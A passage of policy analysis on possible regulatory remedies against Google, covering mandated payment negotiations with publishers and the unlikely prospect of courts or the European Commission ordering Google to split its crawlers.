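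The Commission has the best chance of getting publishers paid in the future. It could follow the French authority and require Google to negotiate with publishers, perhaps with an arbitrator if talks fail. Such an order would help ordinary publishers more than the opt-out does, because Google would have to negotiate even with those it could easily replace. A fair price for their pages would probably be low, though.

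None of these proceedings seems likely to lead to separate crawlers. Mehta rejected a proposal to make Google show people a screen for choosing their search engine, partly on the ground that courts should avoid dictating how a company designs its products. Splitting Googlebot would interfere with Google's design more than a choice screen would. The Commission can order a structural change to a company only if no rule on its conduct would be equally effective, or if such a rule would burden the company more. Google calls crawler separation a structural remedy and would point to its existing opt-out setting as the less burdensome alternative. The Commission would then have to decide whether an opt-out works as well as separate crawlers, a question the CMA has already answered in Google's favour.
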